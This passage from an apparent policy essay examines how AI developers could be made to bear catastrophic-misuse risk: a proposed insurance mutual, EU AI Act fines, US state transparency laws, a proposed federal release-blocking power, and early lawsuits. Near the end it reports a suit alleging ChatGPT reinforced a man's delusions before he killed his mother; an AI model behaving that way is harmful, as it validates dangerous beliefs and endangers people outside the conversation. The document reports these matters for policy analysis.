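Trout proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks through a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they own together. Joint ownership would give them a reason to watch each other's precautions. He would forbid pure captives, insurers that belong to the company they insure, because they leave the risk with the same owner. A mutual that could pay $50 billion would still only raise the ceiling in the earlier example from $100 billion to $150 billion,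 against damage of $1 trillion.

### The law in late 2026

The EU has the strongest general powers to act before a harm occurs. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not reach downloaded copies of open weights.

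The Commission can fine a company for weak safeguards without a victim or proof that a model caused an attack. If the $100 billion company has a yearly turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. If the Commission had a 50 percent chance of finding the weakness and imposed the maximum, the company would expect to lose $300 million, three times its expected liability for the catastrophe. A smaller fine or a lower chance of discovery would reduce that expected loss, and the money would not go to victims.

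US states have concentrated on disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws that Anthropic supported. The California and New York laws require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their tests. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the expected harm in the example. California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which would have used liability to police misuse by customers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

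The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements and on powers designed for other purposes, such as the export controls it used against Fable 5. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a specific power to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, which the company says goes beyond current law. Penalties would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Those limits would exempt small companies, even one that built a dangerous specialised model.

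Anthropic would also require an independent evaluator to review each developer's tests. Amodei compares this to how governments certify aircraft. Such a review could help verify safeguards, provided that the developer could not choose the most lenient evaluator.

Early court cases left causation open. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide and treated its app as a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. In December 2025 the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions before he killed her. Like most potential victims of AI misuse, she was not the user. But the suit does not allege that her son set out to get dangerous information, so a victory for the estate would not settle what a provider owes when a user deliberately defeats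 its safeguards.
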